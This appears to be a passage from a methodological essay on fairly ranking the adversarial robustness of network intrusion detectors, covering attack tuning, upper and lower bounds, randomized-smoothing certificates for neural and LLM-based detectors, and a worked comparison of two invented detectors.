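An effort limit makes less sense for white-box attacks, because the attacker can work offline for as long as necessary. Equal computing time would also make a slow model look more robust, because the attacker gets fewer steps against it. If a gradient takes 1 millisecond on a small network and 100 milliseconds on a large language model, ten seconds allow 10,000 steps against the small network and 100 against the language model.

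To support a general claim that one detector is more robust than another, a tester should tune the attack against each detector until convergence. This comes closest to showing which detector has fewer flows that can evade it at all, which is what most papers mean by robustness. A tester interested in query-limited intruders can also report results for equal attack effort against each detector.

### How much freedom the evaluator has

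One objection to tuning attacks is that it lets the evaluator influence the result. A detector's developers could spend a week tuning attacks against a rival detector and only an afternoon tuning them against their own.

Keeping the best of many attacks is different from tuning a detector on its test data. Each successful attack produces an altered flow, within the limits, that the detector mislabels, and anyone with the detector can check it. More attack effort can only bring a score closer to the true worst case. But a comparison can be unfair if one detector is attacked with more effort than the other, because one score will be further from its true worst case.

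The evaluator can reduce this danger by fixing the procedure in advance and letting the settings vary. For example, the evaluator might double the number of steps until two doublings in a row each lower detection by less than half a point, then try other step sizes, new starting points, another loss and a query attack. If any of these lowers detection by more than half a point, the search continues from there. The evaluator should also run any attack that works against one detector on the other. Publishing the altered flows and the score after each stage lets the developers of the lower-scoring detector check the result and attack the higher-scoring one themselves.

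Such a stopping rule can still end the search too soon, because a search may find few evasions at first and many later, as the genetic search did on the RLN botnet detector. Setting a minimum search length for both detectors helps, as does using attacks that search in different ways.

*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* ranks attacks rather than detectors, using both identical settings and individual tuning. The detectors it attacks were trained by reinforcement learning, meaning they learned from rewards for their decisions. Each attack builds a single perturbation and applies it to all flows. In the main experiments, the study has every attack update its perturbation in steps of the full ε, because individual step sizes would make it unclear whether an attack did well because of its design or its tuning. An additional experiment tries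 five step-size settings for the proposed attack and two rivals, then compares each attack at its best setting. The proposed attack hides the most flows in both comparisons.

The additional experiment mattered because the common setting, full steps, favored the proposed attack. Full steps were one of that attack's two best settings, but one rival attack did best with steps of ε/10 and the other with steps that shrank during the run. Comparing the attacks only at the common setting could have exaggerated the proposed attack's lead.

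Tuning the attack to each detector matters even more when ranking detectors than when ranking attacks. An attack that needs careful tuning is less convenient to use, so a poor result at a common setting can be a fair criticism of the attack. But if it fails against a detector because nobody tuned the attack, the failure is not evidence that the detector is robust.

### Ranking from bounds

Suppose the strongest attacks leave detection at 80% for detector A and 70% for detector B. Both figures are upper bounds, so the true worst cases could be 50% for A and 65% for B. To prove that A is more robust, a tester needs a lower bound for A, $L_A$, that exceeds the upper bound for B, $U_B$:

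$$R_B \le U_B < L_A \le R_A$$

The comparison requires a proof only for the better detector. For the other detector, any attack that brings detection below $L_A$ is enough, even a weak one.

Zaro's results come close to such a proof. At ε = 0.5, exact search showed that the random forest's worst-case detection was at least 98.8%, while a query attack reduced the 1D-CNN's detection to 18.7%. The two tests used different samples of flows, but that could hardly explain an 80-point gap.

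Converged attacks provide some evidence even without a lower bound on robustness. If detector A scores 80% under attack and detector B scores 70%, A's lead is false only when the share of flows with missed evasions is at least ten percentage points higher for A than for B. That is unlikely if gradient, transfer and query attacks have all levelled off against both detectors and the last few attacks changed each score by less than a percentage point. It is quite possible if A's 80% comes from a single attack with default settings.

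Upper bounds can also carry over from one paper to another. Carlini and colleagues say that if a paper claims 99% for a defence and a later attack reduces that to 80%, future comparisons should use 80%. This works only if both papers use the same trained model, test flows and allowed set. Carlini and colleagues consider it meaningless, for example, to compare a defence built for the $L_\infty$ norm with one built for $L_0$.

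### Certificates for neural detectors

Certification provides the missing lower bounds. For neural traffic classifiers, recent methods use randomized smoothing, which builds a new detector from the original. The new detector adds random noise to a flow many times, runs the original on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the flow shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of their labels.

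Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every feature, and the winning label has probability $p$, which is greater than one half. The smoothed detector's label then can't change within an $L_2$ distance of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

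*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies the method to two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, that classify flows written as text. It adds noise only to features that an attacker can set directly, 14 of the 25 in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05 on 14 features allows an $L_2$ distance of up to 0.05 × √14 ≈ 0.19, so a certificate with at least this radius covers every change the budget allows. Certified accuracy, the share of test flows classified correctly with a large enough radius, was 69% for LLaMA3-8B and 55% for Qwen3-8B. Apart from a small chance of error in estimating $p$, no attack within that budget can reduce the smoothed detectors' accuracy on these flows below those figures.

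Li estimates $p$ from 200 noisy copies of each flow, which also makes the certificates looser than they need to be. Even if all 200 copies get the same label, the lower confidence bound on $p$ is only 0.966, which caps the certified radius at 0.456. The median radius equaled this cap for LLaMA3-8B on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and for both models on HIKARI-2021, a dataset of encrypted traffic. With 10,000 copies the cap would be about 0.80, so a larger sample would probably have certified the same detectors against larger perturbations.

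Li also shows that testing two defences on the same model can distort the comparison. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, smoothing only the attacker's features gave LLaMA3-8B a certified accuracy of 76% at a radius of 0.05, while smoothing all features gave 4%. The model had been trained with noise in the attacker's features alone. When Li tested the all-feature method on a model trained with noise in all features, the 72-point lead shrank to between 4 and 19 points, depending on the language model and noise level. Li attributes most of the 72-point gap to the mismatch in training.

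Individual tuning also changed the result on RT-IoT2022, a dataset of Internet-of-Things traffic. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was at most 10% with two noisy copies of each training flow, but with four copies at the same noise level it reached 76% for LLaMA3-8B and 69% for Qwen3-8B.

These certificates don't cover everything an intruder can do. Five of the 14 features on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are TCP flags, which are either 0 or 1. Flipping one is a change of at least 1, and the certified radius at σ = 0.25 is capped at 0.456, so no certificate at that σ covers a flow with even one altered flag. A real intruder can flip a flag and so leave the radius. Li calls the certificate conservative for flags because an attacker inside the radius can't flip one, which is true but doesn't account for intruders who leave it.

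The limits in raw units are also unclear. Li describes the features as standardised, but calculates the size of one packet or byte by dividing by the feature's range, as in min-max scaling. For the flow durations used earlier, ε = 0.05 would be 1.5 seconds with standardisation and 6 seconds with min-max scaling. The test used only 160 flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 40 of them benign, and measured accuracy over four classes without fixing a false-alarm rate.

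Wang and colleagues use a different amount of noise for each feature, so each has its own certified radius. This suits traffic, where a safe change in duration may be very different from a safe change in packet size. They report the average radius over all features and test flows, counting mislabeled flows as zero. For Kitsune on traffic from the Mirai botnet dataset, this average rose from 0.26 to 0.42 when they increased the sample from 1,000 noisy copies to 10,000. Across certification methods, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.42. Some of those methods certify the original network and others a smoothed version, so they don't all test exactly the same detector. But the range still shows that a small certified radius may be due to the method, just as high accuracy under attack may be due to a weak attack.

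An average radius also doesn't show whether the certificate covers a particular attacker. Suppose one detector has certified radii of 0.02 and 1.00 for two features, and another has 0.30 for both. The first has the larger average, 0.51, but only the second detector's certificate covers an attacker who can change the first feature by 0.1. To compare the detectors, the tester has to check whether each flow's certified region contains the whole allowed set.

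In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) certify robustness to padded packets, added delays and inserted dummy packets together, which is closer to what an attacker does to traffic. They tested the method on six traffic models and two datasets, against three categories of attack, and report much stronger guarantees than earlier methods gave. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a certificate for inputs with both continuous and discrete parts. A detector that receives durations and packet sizes along with flags and protocols has inputs of this kind, though the paper isn't about traffic.

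A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed detector, so an operator must deploy that version to benefit from it. Li's procedure runs the language model 220 times per flow, including 20 runs to pick the label. All of these methods also certify particular test flows, and Carlini and colleagues note that such a proof gives no guarantee for any other input.

### Two invented detectors, tested again

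Suppose one paper reports that detector X has 93% accuracy under attack, and another reports that detector Y still detects 71% of malicious flows. Both papers use the same training data and the same 2,000 malicious test flows, and both let the attacker change only those flows, but their other settings differ.

| Setting | Paper on X | Paper on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Accuracy, with 80% benign flows | Detection rate |
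| False-alarm rate | 4% | 1% |
| Scale and budget | Min-max, ε = 0.05 | Z-score, ε = 0.1 |
| Attack | PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | PGD, 100 steps of ε/4 |

The metric comes first. With 80% benign flows and 4% false alarms, X's accuracy of 93% implies a detection rate $D$ that satisfies

$$0.8 \times 0.96 + 0.2\,D = 0.93$$

so $D$ is 81%. Raising X's alarm threshold until its false-alarm rate is also 1% lowers detection to 74%.

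Next, the tester sets the raw limits. The attacker of interest can change a flow's duration by 3 seconds, its bytes by 2,000 and its packets by 10. Y's paper used these limits, which are a tenth of the standard deviations of 30 seconds, 20,000 bytes and 100 packets. X's paper allowed changes of 6 seconds, 5,000 bytes and 25 packets, which are 5% of the ranges its scale divides by (120 seconds, 100,000 bytes and 500 packets). The correct budgets on X's scale are 0.025 for duration and 0.02 for bytes and packets. With these smaller changes, X detects 85% of the flows under its original attack.

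X's paper used only ten small steps. The tester now attacks both detectors with PGD, doubling the number of steps until the detection rate levels off. The tester also adds ten random starts, a second loss function, a transfer attack and a query attack. A flow counts as detected only if the detector flags it under every attack.

| Stage | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 93% (accuracy) | 71% |
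| Detection rate for both | 81% | 71% |
| 1% false alarms for both | 74% | 71% |
| Same raw limits, original attacks | 85% | 71% |
| Same raw limits, converged attacks | 61% | 69% |

The ranking of X and Y has reversed. Correcting the limits helped X, but the stronger attacks lowered its score by 24 points and Y's by only 2. A tester who had matched everything except the attack would have put X 14 points ahead.

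Since both detectors faced the same flows, the tester can compare them flow by flow. Suppose Y alone detects 360 flows, X alone detects 200, and they agree on the rest. Y's lead is 160 flows, or 8 points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{360 + 200 - 160^2/2000}}{2000} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval for Y's lead runs from about 5.7 to 10.3 points. It reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test flows, so the tester also retrains both detectors five times. If Y leads every time, the lead is unlikely to be due to a lucky training run. Repeating the test at half and double the perturbation limits would show whether Y's lead depends on the budget.

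Y is then probably more robust than X, but this isn't yet proven. If a verification method proves that Y detects 64% of the flows under every allowed perturbation, Y is certainly more robust for these two trained models, test flows and limits, because X detects at most 61%. If it proves only 52%, the ranking still depends on how thorough the attacks were. A smoothing certificate of 64% would settle the ranking only for the smoothed version of Y.

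Retesting like this requires the trained models and their scaling parameters. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they examined in 2018 as evaluating them. The table lists what a report needs to state for others to check or repeat its comparison.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Data | Dataset release, training and test split, number of test flows per attack family |
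| Detectors | Features, scaling parameters, training method, number of training runs, where to get the trained models |
| Allowed set | Features the attacker can change, raw limit for each, validity rules, norm, matching ε for each detector |
| Attacker | Goal, knowledge of each detector, any limit on queries |
| Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate and the benign flows used to set it |
| Attacks | Algorithm, loss, starting points, steps, step size, restarts and queries for each detector, and how the tester chose them |
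| Convergence | Detection at the final number of steps and at twice that number |
| Results | Detection before the attack, under each attack and under all attacks flow by flow, at several budgets |
| Lower bounds | Method, sample size, confidence level, and whether the proof covers the original or a smoothed detector |
| Uncertainty | Flow-by-flow difference with its confidence interval, and the range across training runs |
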